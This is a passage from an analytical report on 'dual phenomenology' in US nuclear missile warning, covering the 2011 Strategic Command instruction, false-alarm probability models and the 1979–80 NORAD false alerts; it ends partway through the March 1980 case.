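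Hart and Goldwater defended these early moves because aircraft have only a few minutes to get clear of their bases. SAC's commander could also send the bombers to holding points in the air, according to Marsh, but only the president could order a missile launch.

After false alerts in June 1980, SAC began requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare the data coming directly from the sensors with the data coming through NORAD before alerting the crews. This protected against faults in NORAD's computers and communications, but it was not dual phenomenology, because both sets of data could come from the same satellite. A convincing but false satellite report could still send the crews to their aircraft.

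More evidence was required for steps where a mistake would do more harm. Starting an engine required only one report, and even a bomber in flight could turn back. But protective steps also have risks. Marsh warns that errors are more likely to compound when activity around a possible threat increases, so the system's complexity may amplify mistakes once forces are on alert.

### The 2011 instruction

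Strategic Command issued its instruction on missile warning, SI 534-16, on 26 September 2011. In 2018 it released a redacted copy to the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes, the institute's director, analysed its 111 pages in July 2026. Hayes acknowledges that Strategic Command may have since replaced the instruction, but considers the main design still relevant. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is replacing many parts of the wider nuclear command system.

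The instruction divides warning into three tasks:

1. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise and known satellites.
2. Discrimination means working out, from features such as location and heading, whether the event threatens American interests.
3. Notification means sending the results to the command centres by computer or by voice, with enough detail to establish who launched what, when and where.

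A missile counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces, national security interests or allies. Planned American and Canadian launches go into a separate category. NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America. Regional commanders report on attacks on forces and allies in their areas, and Strategic Command takes over the assessment if the responsible regional command can't provide one.

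The instruction mentions "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences, which look like successors to the conferences of 1980. It also provides for sensor sites to report by voice if the data lines or the Cheyenne Mountain computers fail.

Dual phenomenology enters through "warning coverage", the measure of detection by infrared and radar together. Each sensor system receives a grade for the share of a defined threat area that it covers:

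| Grade | Share of the threat area covered |
|---|---|
| Red | Less than 25 per cent |
| Yellow | 25 to 74.9 per cent |
| Green | 75 per cent or more |

These grades describe coverage and not the chance of detecting a given missile or the rate of false reports. Two green grades do not guarantee that both kinds of sensor cover most of the area, either. If infrared and radar each cover 75 per cent of the same area, the part covered by both could be anywhere between 75 per cent and

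75 + 75 − 100 = 50 per cent.

At 50 per cent each, two yellow systems might not overlap, in which case no launch from that area could be confirmed. Hayes quotes no rule for combining the two grades, so Strategic Command may deal with the overlap elsewhere.

The instruction repeatedly requires warning of an attack on North America to be "unambiguous". Hayes objects that real information is usually degraded, and that a system designed around unambiguous data may mislead its users. His objection is reasonable, since the instruction also states that some false reports will always occur. Using two kinds of sensor can reduce ambiguity, but commanders still need a procedure for cases that remain ambiguous.

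### Faster warning for forces abroad

The military calls the faster, less certain reports that troops overseas receive about short-range missiles "assured" warning. "Assured" here means that troops can count on receiving a warning, though some warnings will be false.

In 2011, Army ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan received data directly from infrared satellites. The station that first detected a launch opened a voice conference and read out a fixed script giving its call sign, whether there was one launch or several, the country nearest the launch point and, where local plans required it, the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center joined the conference, checked whether the report was real and then gave a corrected summary, so troops received the first warning before the check was finished.

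The coverage grades reflect this choice. For a region abroad to be graded green, the highest grade, infrared satellites must cover all of it from two angles, but the grade does not require a sensor that detects a second physical effect.

In peacetime an operator at one of these stations had to take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. The site commander could cut this to one action in a crisis. The second action prevents an accidental release but adds no evidence about the missile. If a station sent a false report, it had to cancel the report at once. If it failed to report a real launch that met the criteria, the instruction classed this as "mission failure".

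The two standards suit the different responses, but the two warning systems share satellites and a control station. Hayes worries that an error in a regional crisis could pass into the global system within seconds. He gives no case in which this has happened, and under the instruction, regional and strategic data travel on separate communications networks. But a fault in the shared equipment could still affect both systems.

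### What the rule binds

Writers use "dual phenomenology" for three commitments, some much stronger than others: a way of designing the sensor network, a standard for NORAD's assessment, and a condition on the president's decision to launch.

The evidence for a design commitment is solid, and the coverage grades show that it still applied in 2011. It binds the people who buy, place and maintain the sensors, but by itself it does not prevent an officer from reporting an attack that only one sensor has detected.

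Public sources disagree on how strictly the rule binds NORAD's assessment. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), an Institute for Defense Analyses study requested by Congress, says that signals of an attack on the United States "must satisfy" dual phenomenology before they count as a viable threat. It places this check between a review by human analysts, who also consider the international situation, and a conference that draws on several sources of information.

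*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, uses weaker language, saying that two independent sources that work on different physical principles "help clarify" the situation and give the assessment the greatest credibility. The assessment combines sensor data with the judgement of NORAD's commander, and the president receives it through an emergency conference, whatever the type of event.

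Neither text settles the matter. Chambers and colleagues take their definition of the two sources from the 2016 edition of the Pentagon's handbook, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The 2020 edition, *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook*, describes itself as "neither authoritative nor directive" and refers readers to the Pentagon's formal directives for definitive guidance.

Marsh's distinction between levels of confidence could plausibly reconcile them. NORAD's commander reports high confidence when more than one family of sensors has confirmed the threat, and can still report a threat with low confidence without that confirmation. Marsh is inconsistent about when a missile attack conference is called. In one passage it follows a high-confidence assessment, but in the detailed timeline the commander calls it with either high or low confidence.

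More recent evidence also suggests that the president can hear of an attack before NORAD is sure of it. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, write that the White House receives an alert when the sensor data indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence". Most likely, the two kinds of sensor must agree before NORAD reports its highest confidence, but not before the president is told.

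No public source shows that the rule limits the president's power to order a launch. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. This authority rests largely on policy dating to 1948, supported by the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. Marsh also leaves the decision with the president, and considers a launch on a low-confidence report possible but unlikely.

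Confirmation does not oblige the president to launch. Chambers and colleagues stress that the president can take as long as needed and can decide not to respond with nuclear weapons at all. They also write that successive administrations have kept the option of launching before U.S. missiles are destroyed, while maintaining a policy of not relying on it. Classified procedures may be stricter than the public ones. On the public evidence, dual phenomenology determines how confidently NORAD can tell the president that an attack is under way, and the president decides how to respond.

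### The minutes available in an ICBM attack

Marsh's 1985 timeline shows how these steps fit into a 30-minute flight. The figures are illustrative estimates for a Soviet attack in peacetime, assuming all communications keep working.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | First "quick look" report from the satellite |
| 2 | Satellite report complete, with launch point and heading |
| 2.5 | Computers classify the launch as a threat, and a missile display conference can begin |
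| 5.5 to 9.5 | Radar detects the missile |
| 6 to 10 | NORAD's commander states a level of confidence |
| 24 to 27 | Last moment for a launch order |
| 30 | Impact |

The latest time for a launch order depends on how long the order takes to carry out. Staff must encrypt and send it, and missile crews must decode it, verify it and unlock their weapons. Marsh allows three minutes for this at best, but considers six more realistic because a real launch order would shock and confuse people. The president would have 17 to 21 minutes to decide if the launch takes three minutes, and 14 to 18 if it takes six. The lower figure in each range applies when radar detects the missiles later, which is more likely if they come from silos deep inside Russia.

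Waiting for the radar shortens the president's decision time by less than these figures might suggest, because the conferences take up some of the same minutes. In Marsh's timeline, which includes the conferences, a president who acts on the satellite report alone has about 20.5 minutes to decide. If NORAD's commander waits for a radar report that arrives at 9.5 minutes, the president has about 17.5. Waiting for a second, physically different report therefore shortens the decision time by about three minutes in an ICBM attack. The same delay can use up all the decision time when a submarine fires from close to the coast.

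A false alarm can also become clear when the predicted time passes without an impact. Marsh notes that if the computers predict an impact in 10 minutes and the officers are still conferring after 15, there was probably no launch.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the president much less time than Marsh does, reporting that analysts expect the president to have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The estimates probably differ because Marsh gives the president nearly all the time between NORAD's assessment and the last moment for an order, although aides need some of that time to reach the president, connect the advisers and explain the choices. If only ten minutes remain after that, the three minutes spent waiting for radar matter much more.

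The satellites, radars and computers have changed since 1985, so the times for individual steps may be out of date. Better equipment may shorten the processing, but it can't greatly change how long an ICBM takes to climb above the horizon. The option to launch within this window also remains. According to the National Security Archive (2019), George W. Bush, as a candidate, criticised keeping so many weapons on high alert, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the missiles' readiness to launch on warning.

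Falcone and colleagues want to remove the time limit. Their proposal, which builds on an idea from James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, would let the president order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. Officers could wait for more sensor reports or for an explosion, and the order would stand even if the president died or lost contact. They argue that waiting would not disarm the country, citing simulations in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survive a first strike. They admit that an enemy might plant a convincing false signal in several systems and then cut communications, leaving no way to cancel the order.

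Chambers and colleagues oppose giving up the prompt option because, they argue, Russia would be more confident of a successful first strike if it knew that American ICBMs would stay in their silos. But they expect real pressure to launch quickly only in a massive attack on American nuclear forces, which they consider extremely unlikely. In a smaller attack, hundreds of other ICBMs would remain, along with the submarines at sea, and the president could wait for the second sensor and then for much more evidence.

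## The arithmetic of two independent alarms

Waiting for radar takes about three minutes in an ICBM attack. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much evidence the radar report adds, which is less if the radar could be wrong for the same reason as the satellite.

### What each report adds to the odds

Officers who receive a warning need to know how likely an attack is, given the report. The answer depends on how likely an attack was beforehand and on how much more often the sensor produces such a report during an attack than at other times. Statisticians call that multiple the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

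odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose that on a quiet day the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000,000, and that an infrared report is 10,000 times likelier during an attack than without one. These numbers are illustrative. The report raises the odds to

1/1,000,000 × 10,000 = 1/100

A false alarm is still 100 times likelier than an attack, even with a very good sensor, because attacks are so rare. Suppose a radar then reports the same launch, with an equally high likelihood ratio and no cause of error in common with the satellite. The odds become

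1/100 × 10,000 = 100/1

After a second, independent report, an attack is 100 times more likely than a false alarm. But if the second report comes from another screen that displays the same satellite's data, that screen will show a launch whenever the satellite reports one, correctly or not. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds of an attack stay at 1 to 100.

Many real pairs of sources fall between these extremes. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) handles such cases with conditional probabilities, estimating the chance of each event given the events before it. A warning centre needs to estimate how often the radar channel will also report a launch when the satellite's report is false. If a shared fault makes this happen 1 time in 100, the likelihood ratio of the radar report drops from 10,000 to about 100, and the final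 odds are roughly even instead of 100 to 1.

A radar that finds nothing also provides evidence. If it misses 5 per cent of attacks and nearly always finds nothing when there is no attack, then finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 and lowers the odds of an attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000. This applies only after the missile should have risen above the radar's horizon.

The starting odds matter just as much. If commanders in a crisis put the odds of an attack at 1 to 1,000, one infrared report raises them to 10 to 1. The report now looks convincing, even though the sensor is no more reliable than on a quiet day. These starting odds are a matter of judgement, and nobody has observed a warning sensor during a real nuclear attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of how to treat radar and satellite signals, warns that the probabilities may be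 "fuzzy" because analysts have so little evidence for estimating them.

### Two false alarms at once, by chance

Even sensors with nothing in common will sometimes raise false alarms at the same time. Suppose the satellites produce a false alarms a year, each of which takes officers a time s to resolve. The radars produce b a year, and each takes a time t. A satellite alarm is then standing for a fraction a × s of the year, so radar alarms arrive during one at a rate of b × a × s. Satellite alarms arrive during a radar alarm at a rate of a × b × t. Adding the two gives

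rate of coincidence = a × b × (s + t)

The formula is accurate as long as alarms are standing for only a small part of the year.

Take 78 satellite alarms a year, 1 radar alarm a year, and 10 minutes to resolve each. These rates are illustrative. NORAD held 78 display conferences on possible threats in 1979, but the public record does not divide them between satellites and radars. A year has 525,600 minutes, so

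78 × 1 × 20/525,600 ≈ 0.003 a year

or one coincidence in about 340 years. Many of these coincidences would not look like an attack. The satellite report has to come first, which removes half of them and lengthens the wait to about 670 years. The reports must also agree on the launch point and timing. If only one pair in ten did so, the wait would be about 6,700 years.

Because the formula multiplies the two rates, halving both cuts coincidences to a quarter. Resolving alarms faster also helps, since a short alarm leaves less time for another to overlap it. Two mediocre sensors can therefore be very reliable together if their errors are independent.

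### Causes that reach both channels

Suppose 1 in 100 of the 78 alarms has a cause that also produces a false report in the radar channel. That gives

0.01 × 78 = 0.78 a year

or about one every 15 months, some 260 times more often than chance produces one. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for this problem, for instance to estimate how often a pump and its backup will fail together. They divide a component's failures into those that affect it alone and a fraction β that affects its partner as well. Adapted to the two alarm channels, the model gives

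rate of double alarms = β × a + (1 − β) × a × b × (s + t)

With β at 1 per cent, the first term is 0.78 and the second is 0.003. Cutting the radar's own false alarms by 90 per cent would change the total by less than 0.5 per cent, so better sensors would hardly help. The two terms are equal when β is about 0.00004, or 1 alarm in 26,000. Above that value, shared causes produce most of the double alarms.

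Operating experience can hardly show that β is so low. If n alarms pass without a single shared one, the highest value of β that the record leaves open, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

NORAD evaluated 999 possible threats from 1977 to 1983. Even if none had involved a shared cause, the upper limit on the rate of shared causes would be about 0.3 per cent, nearly 80 times the break-even value. Engineers therefore have to use the system's design to argue that the two channels are independent, by tracing which parts they share.

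Sensors that respond to different physical effects lower β only for errors that start at the sensor. In the RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett gives the faulty computer chip of 1980 as an example of a cause outside the sensors. Barrett also warns that real launches could look like an attack on both channels as ballistic missiles spread to more countries, or if the United States fires ICBMs with conventional warheads.

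The danger of sensors sharing a way of failing was familiar by the 1980s. *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), a set of notes on nuclear command systems, summarises Carter's 1987 analysis. Redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports on the same day, but the system "may defeat itself" if they can fail in the same way.

### More missed attacks

Requiring two reports makes false alarms rarer but makes the system more likely to miss an attack. If each sensor detects 95 per cent of attacks, and their misses are independent, the chance that both detect one is

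0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9975

| What counts as an attack | Attacks reported | False alarms, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite report | 95% | 78 a year |
| A radar report | 95% | 1 a year |
| Either report | 99.75% | 79 a year |
| Both reports | 90.25% | 1 in about 340 years |

A system that requires both reports misses nearly one attack in ten, while one that accepts either misses one in 400. American procedure in 1980 used both rules. A single report was enough to alert the bomber crews, but NORAD's highest confidence required agreement between the two kinds of sensor.

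Designers can recover some of the lost detections by lowering the thresholds. If each sensor then detects 97.5 per cent of attacks, the two together detect 95 per cent, as many as the satellites alone did at their original threshold. If the change also multiplies each sensor's false alarms by ten, which is only a guess, chance coincidences become 100 times more common. They would then happen about once every 3.4 years, still far fewer than the 78 false alarms a year from the satellites alone. The advantage shrinks if false alarms from shared causes also become more common at the lower thresholds.

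The 95 per cent figures apply to an attack by a single missile. If the enemy fires two, and missing one does not change a sensor's chance of missing the other, each sensor detects at least one of them 99.75 per cent of the time, and both sensors do so 99.5 per cent of the time. A large attack would therefore almost certainly appear on both sensors unless one was out of order, in which case a strict rule requiring two reports could not confirm the attack.

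Waiting for a second alarm also takes time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) presents a Bayesian model for intelligence analysts in which the timing of a warning must balance false alerts against missed ones and leave enough time for the planned response.

### Marsh's estimate

Marsh used this kind of arithmetic to compare launch on warning with launch under attack. She counted NORAD's six threat assessment conferences as false alarms and took the rate to be one a year. If the president acted on a single kind of sensor, the average time before a false alarm led to war could be as short as one year. Marsh calls this a lower bound because the alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the president.

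Under launch under attack, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time Marsh allows for carrying out a launch order. In a 30-minute ICBM attack, the second must therefore start within 27 minutes of the first. Marsh assumes that alarms arrive independently at a constant average rate λ, so the chance that the next one arrives within k minutes is

1 − e^(−λk) ≈ λk = 27/525,600 ≈ 0.000051

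At one alarm a year, this would happen about once in 19,467 years. For a submarine attack, with a nine-minute window, it would happen about once in 58,400 years.

These figures are also lower bounds. Marsh pooled satellite and radar alarms, so some of the pairs come from two sensors of the same kind. If half the alarms came from each kind and only mixed pairs counted, the wait in the ICBM case would double to about 39,000 years. Her rate is also slightly too high, because the table that lists the six conferences covers seven years, not six. Correcting that alone would lengthen the wait from 19,467 years to about 26,500.

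The assumption of independence affects the result far more than either correction, and the alarms used to estimate the rate give little support for it. Marsh writes that in each of the six cases the sensor site had no launch on its display. That cannot be true of the 1979 alarm from the Mt. Hebo radar, which had tracked a falling rocket body. If it is true of most of the others, they arose in the computers and communication lines after the sensors, where a fault can affect satellite and radar data alike. If there were one false alarm a year and 1 per cent of them had a cause that affected both sensor systems, a double alarm would occur about once a century. Marsh's 19,467 years is therefore an estimate only of the average wait for independent false alarms to coincide by chance. Marsh acknowledges that sabotage and the spread of nuclear weapons would shorten the wait.

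### What counts as a false alarm

Linn Sennott, a mathematician, and Brian Crissey reached a much more worrying result with queuing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In their model, false alarms are the customers and the command system is a single clerk who serves them one at a time. The danger comes when a new alarm arrives before the officers have cleared the last one.

*Overlapping False Alarms* (Sennott, 1988) presents the results for general readers. Sennott counted 1,152 "moderately serious" false alarms from 1977 to 1984, or 144 a year, all of them missile display conferences on possible threats. The time needed to resolve an alarm was not public, so she used 3.5 minutes, halfway between a reported minimum of one minute and an alarm known to have lasted six. Under that assumption, two alarms would overlap about once every seven years.

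Sennott also calculated how often dual phenomenology itself would fail, by which she meant that a radar false alarm arrives while officers are still resolving a satellite one:

| Satellite false alarms a year | Radar false alarms a year | Years until a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,500 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 100 | 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 15 |
| 200 | 200 | 3.8 |

Multiplying the two rates together and then by 3.5 minutes gives the same figures, so Sennott's method agrees with the coincidence formula when the satellite alarm comes first. She also assumes the alarms are independent, and notes that correlated alarms would make failures more frequent.

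Marsh had reviewed the earlier version of this work and objected to it. Sennott and Crissey counted every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. Marsh counts an alarm as false only if a display shows missiles heading for defended territory, with impact points there, when no such missiles exist, and the alarm reaches a threat assessment conference before anyone confirms the threat. By her definition there had been six false alarms in seven years, compared with 999 display conferences.

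Nearly all the disagreement comes from the alarm rate. Marsh's wait of 19,467 years is about 2,700 times Sennott's seven. The formula squares the alarm rate, so assuming 144 alarms a year instead of one shortens the wait by a factor of about 20,700. Marsh's window of 27 minutes is nearly eight times Sennott's 3.5, which reduces the factor to about 2,700. Neither author found a flaw in the other's mathematics that would account for the gap.

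Marsh has the better argument about what the conferences were. Many display conferences concerned real launches, including Soviet missile tests, which the sensors had reported correctly. Two such events at once, perhaps a test in Siberia and a satellite falling over the Pacific, would not look like one attack, because the launch and impact points would differ. Sennott's table therefore shows how often officers would have had two unresolved events at the same time, and "failure" is too strong a word for that. If only 1 overlapping pair in 100 matched, her 15-year estimate would become 1,500 years.

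Sennott's concern applies better to a crisis. She argues that the frequent alarms officers usually regard as less serious may be the most dangerous, because overlapping alarms seem to corroborate each other and leaders may already fear an attack. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) applied the NORAD data to a lengthy crisis in which both superpowers had adopted launch on warning, and concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of such crises. That figure assumes leaders have given up the second check, so it measures the danger of doing without dual phenomenology.

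Marsh also rejected a model by Bernard Bereanu, in which the American and Soviet warning and launch systems form one automatic chain, so that a false alarm on either side launches both arsenals. She replied that separate computers handled warning and launching, and that trained staff judged the data at every step.

### A fault tree for war by mistake

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used a fault tree to combine false alarms with estimates of how leaders would respond. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a disaster and works down through the events that could produce it. Analysts multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen, and add the rates of events when any one of them would be enough.

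At the top of this tree is a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a mistaken warning. In calm periods, three things must happen:

1. A false alarm must reach a threat assessment conference.
2. Officers must promote it to a missile attack conference.
3. The president must decide to launch.

The model uses equivalent steps for Russia. It has separate branches for crises and for terrorist nuclear attacks that look like an attack by the other country. Its median estimate is that such terrorist attacks cause serious false warnings far less often than ordinary false alarms do.

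Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require satellite and radar reports in calm periods but accept one kind of sensor in a crisis. They rely on Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared sensors, radar and strategic intelligence (information about the enemy's intentions and preparations). Reports from any two justified high confidence, so in a tense period one false sensor report could have been enough to reach that level. Because NORAD also feared sabotage, in a crisis it would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

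In Bayes' terms, strategic intelligence can raise the starting odds of an attack, but it cannot show whether a particular satellite report is true. At 78 alarms a year, about six would arrive in a 30-day crisis, and each could meet the lower standard if officers failed to resolve it in time. At the illustrative rates used earlier, the chance of two independent sensors raising false alarms at the same time during those 30 days is about 1 in 4,000.

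This assumption may be out of date for the United States. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a study of weapons that approach through low orbit, states that under current doctrine the country can launch its silo-based missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. Other public sources describe no such limit on the president's authority, so the requirement may be part of military plans that a president could override.

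In the crisis branch, even a display conference becomes dangerous if officers cannot resolve it in time. Barrett and colleagues give the chance of that as

e^(−w/y)

where w is the time available for a decision and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. Suppose y is 3.5 minutes. With 20 minutes for an apparent ICBM attack on the United States, about 1 alarm in 300 would remain unresolved. With just over three minutes for an apparent submarine attack, about 4 in 10 would. The formula assumes that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no data to confirm this.

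Several of the inputs are guesses:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Display conferences a year | 43 to 255 | NORAD's counts for 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences a year | 0 or 2 | NORAD's counts for 1977–83 |
| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Two reported durations |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Judgement from one to three crises in 50 years |
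| Share of warnings that concern ICBMs | Anything from 0 to 100% | Guess |
| Chance that a leader launches on a serious false warning in a calm period | Average of one third | One case, a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100%, average one half | Guess, with no cases |

Barrett and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges and calculated the yearly probability of a mistaken launch for each. They ran the model twice, because experts disagree about whether a leader would ever believe a false warning in a calm period:

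| Yearly probability of a mistaken launch | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90 per cent range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The median of 0.009 a year is about one mistaken launch every 110 years. But the upper end of the 90 per cent range is 350 times the lower end if leaders might launch at any time, and 5,000 times the lower end if they would launch only in a crisis.

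The false-alarm data affect these results less than they seem to. Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance of promotion to an attack conference from the number of threat assessment conferences that ended without one. If n conferences have passed, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). NORAD's average of 0.86 a year, doubled to include Russia, gives about 63 conferences in the 37 years the model covers, and so a promotion rate of

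1.7 × 1/65 ≈ 0.026 a year

Halving the number of conferences also roughly halves the evidence that officers stop them, so the result is still about 0.025. The researchers acknowledge this. The estimate for calm periods therefore depends mostly on the number of years without an attack conference and on the guess that a leader would launch one time in three. If a leader would launch one time in 100, that part of the risk would be about 33 times smaller.

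The model also relies on a disputed definition of a threat assessment conference. Barrett and colleagues describe it as the stage reached once a second sensor system has corroborated the first. According to Marsh, NORAD's commander could call one without a second detection, and nobody had confirmed the threat in any of the six recorded cases. If Marsh is right, the model counts unconfirmed alarms as cases of two sensors agreeing, so it cannot show how often they would agree by mistake.

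Barrett and colleagues checked their results against history. With no mistaken launch in 37 years, the formula used above for shared causes gives an upper limit of about 0.08 a year. Their mean estimates fall below that limit, but much lower estimates would too, so the check is weak. They consider some of their inputs too high, including the chance of a crisis, while their model leaves out many ways the system could fail. They also assume that Russia's warning system works much like the American one, and that alarm rates have stayed the same since 1983.

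They advise readers to rely more on ranges and trends than on single values. The model can still help to compare remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, officers would have more time to resolve each alarm, so the median would fall from 0.009 to 0.003. If both took their forces off high alert half the time, it would fall to 0.005. The gain from moving the submarines depends on how often a false warning appears to come from one, which the researchers had to guess. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, later listed 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could start. Only some involve false alarms, so even an accurate figure for mistaken launches would cover only part of the risk.

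## What the second check did in four American alerts, 1979 and 1980

NORAD's counts of alarms do not show how often a second sensor stopped one. Declassified records give more detail on the four alarms that reached a threat assessment conference, the second of three conference levels, between October 1979 and June 1980. None of the four was the case the rule seems designed for, in which a satellite mistakes something for a launch and a radar then finds no missile.

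| Date | First report | Evidence that settled it | Time taken | What forces did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | One coastal radar reports a submarine missile | No track on a second radar, and no impact | Until the predicted impact time passed | No recorded action |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated mass attack appears on live screens | Satellites and radars show nothing | Six to eight minutes | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post take off |
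| 15 March 1980 | Soviet submarine missiles, one apparently able to reach North America | Predicted impact in Kamchatka | Five minutes | SAC changes its readiness, and the airborne command post starts to roll |
| 3 June 1980 | False counts of missiles at SAC, then at the Pentagon | Satellites and radars show nothing | 32 minutes | Bomber crews start engines, and the Pacific airborne command post takes off |
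| 6 June 1980 (recurrence, no threat assessment conference) | The same fault | The same | 17 minutes | Some bomber crews start engines |

### A radar track off Oregon

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979 the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles (280 kilometres) off Oregon. Under the procedures, the duty officer should have added Brzezinski, the defense secretary and General Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to the call. The officer considered doing so but decided against it, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

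A second radar guards against a fault at one station, but it is the same kind of sensor, so it would also track a harmless object that the first had mistaken for a missile. Odom does not mention the infrared satellites, which should have detected a real launch first, so it is unclear whether anyone consulted them.

The cause is less certain than the Senate report suggests. Hart and Goldwater blamed a rocket body falling out of orbit. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that investigators had found no malfunction, that further work had made a falling object seem less likely, and that the radar's software should have recognised one. The senators, writing a year later, may have had better information, but they do not explain how anyone identified the object.

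Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while four or five minutes remained. NORAD probably meant the equipment, not the threat, since in later records it reported its confidence in the system separately from its own assessment. A radar that is working properly can still track something other than a missile, as PARCS, the radar in North Dakota, had done a few weeks earlier. It reported a track with high confidence, and the track was accurate, but the object was falling space debris.

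### Simulated missiles on live screens

In November 1979 staff at Cheyenne Mountain planned to test new warning software by simulating a world war on an off-line backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force. On the morning of 9 November the simulated data got into the live system. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the data flowed for three minutes, and the computers passed it on to the other command posts. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The test's designers had meant the data to resemble an attack, so NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false.

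According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account, forwarded by Odom (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds because they received some sensor data directly, not only through NORAD. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none and the satellites had registered no launches. Brown noted that both kinds of sensor were working normally. This matters because the lack of a detection is evidence against an attack only if officers know that the sensor would have detected one.

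The satellites should detect a launch first, so officers who saw hundreds of missiles in flight and nothing from the satellites did not have to wait for more data. The same reasoning had helped in June 1978, when a computer error in PARCS set off a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978) wrote in *Daily Report Item* that an attack seemed very unlikely from the start because PARCS was one of the last sensors in the warning sequence.

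Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation says NORAD took eight minutes to state that it was confident no attack was under way. The two accounts may use different start or end points. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct nuclear forces, without the president on board. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. Forden, in an account for PBS, says the control centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Both statements can be true if the crews got the warning without an order to change their readiness.

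Investigators never found out exactly how the test data reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulation was part of a software test and appeared on the live display for unknown reasons. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that nobody could reproduce the failure and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

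The former CIA director Robert Gates may have merged the November alert with that of 3 June 1980 in a well-known story. In a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes, Gates repeats what Brzezinski had told him: Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. But the November alert began shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS. The June alert began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington, the screens that night showed 200 and 2,020 missiles, and Odom monitored the conference.

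The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the United States replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought false alerts were not rare and was disturbed by how complacently officials handled them.

### A real launch and a wrong forecast

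Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. Hart and Goldwater date the launches to 15 March 1980. In Washington it was still the evening of the 14th. Launches from that area were not unusual, but one missile had an odd "threat fan". A threat fan is the range of places where a missile might come down, given its heading and the part of its path that sensors have measured. In Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), the fan covers Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

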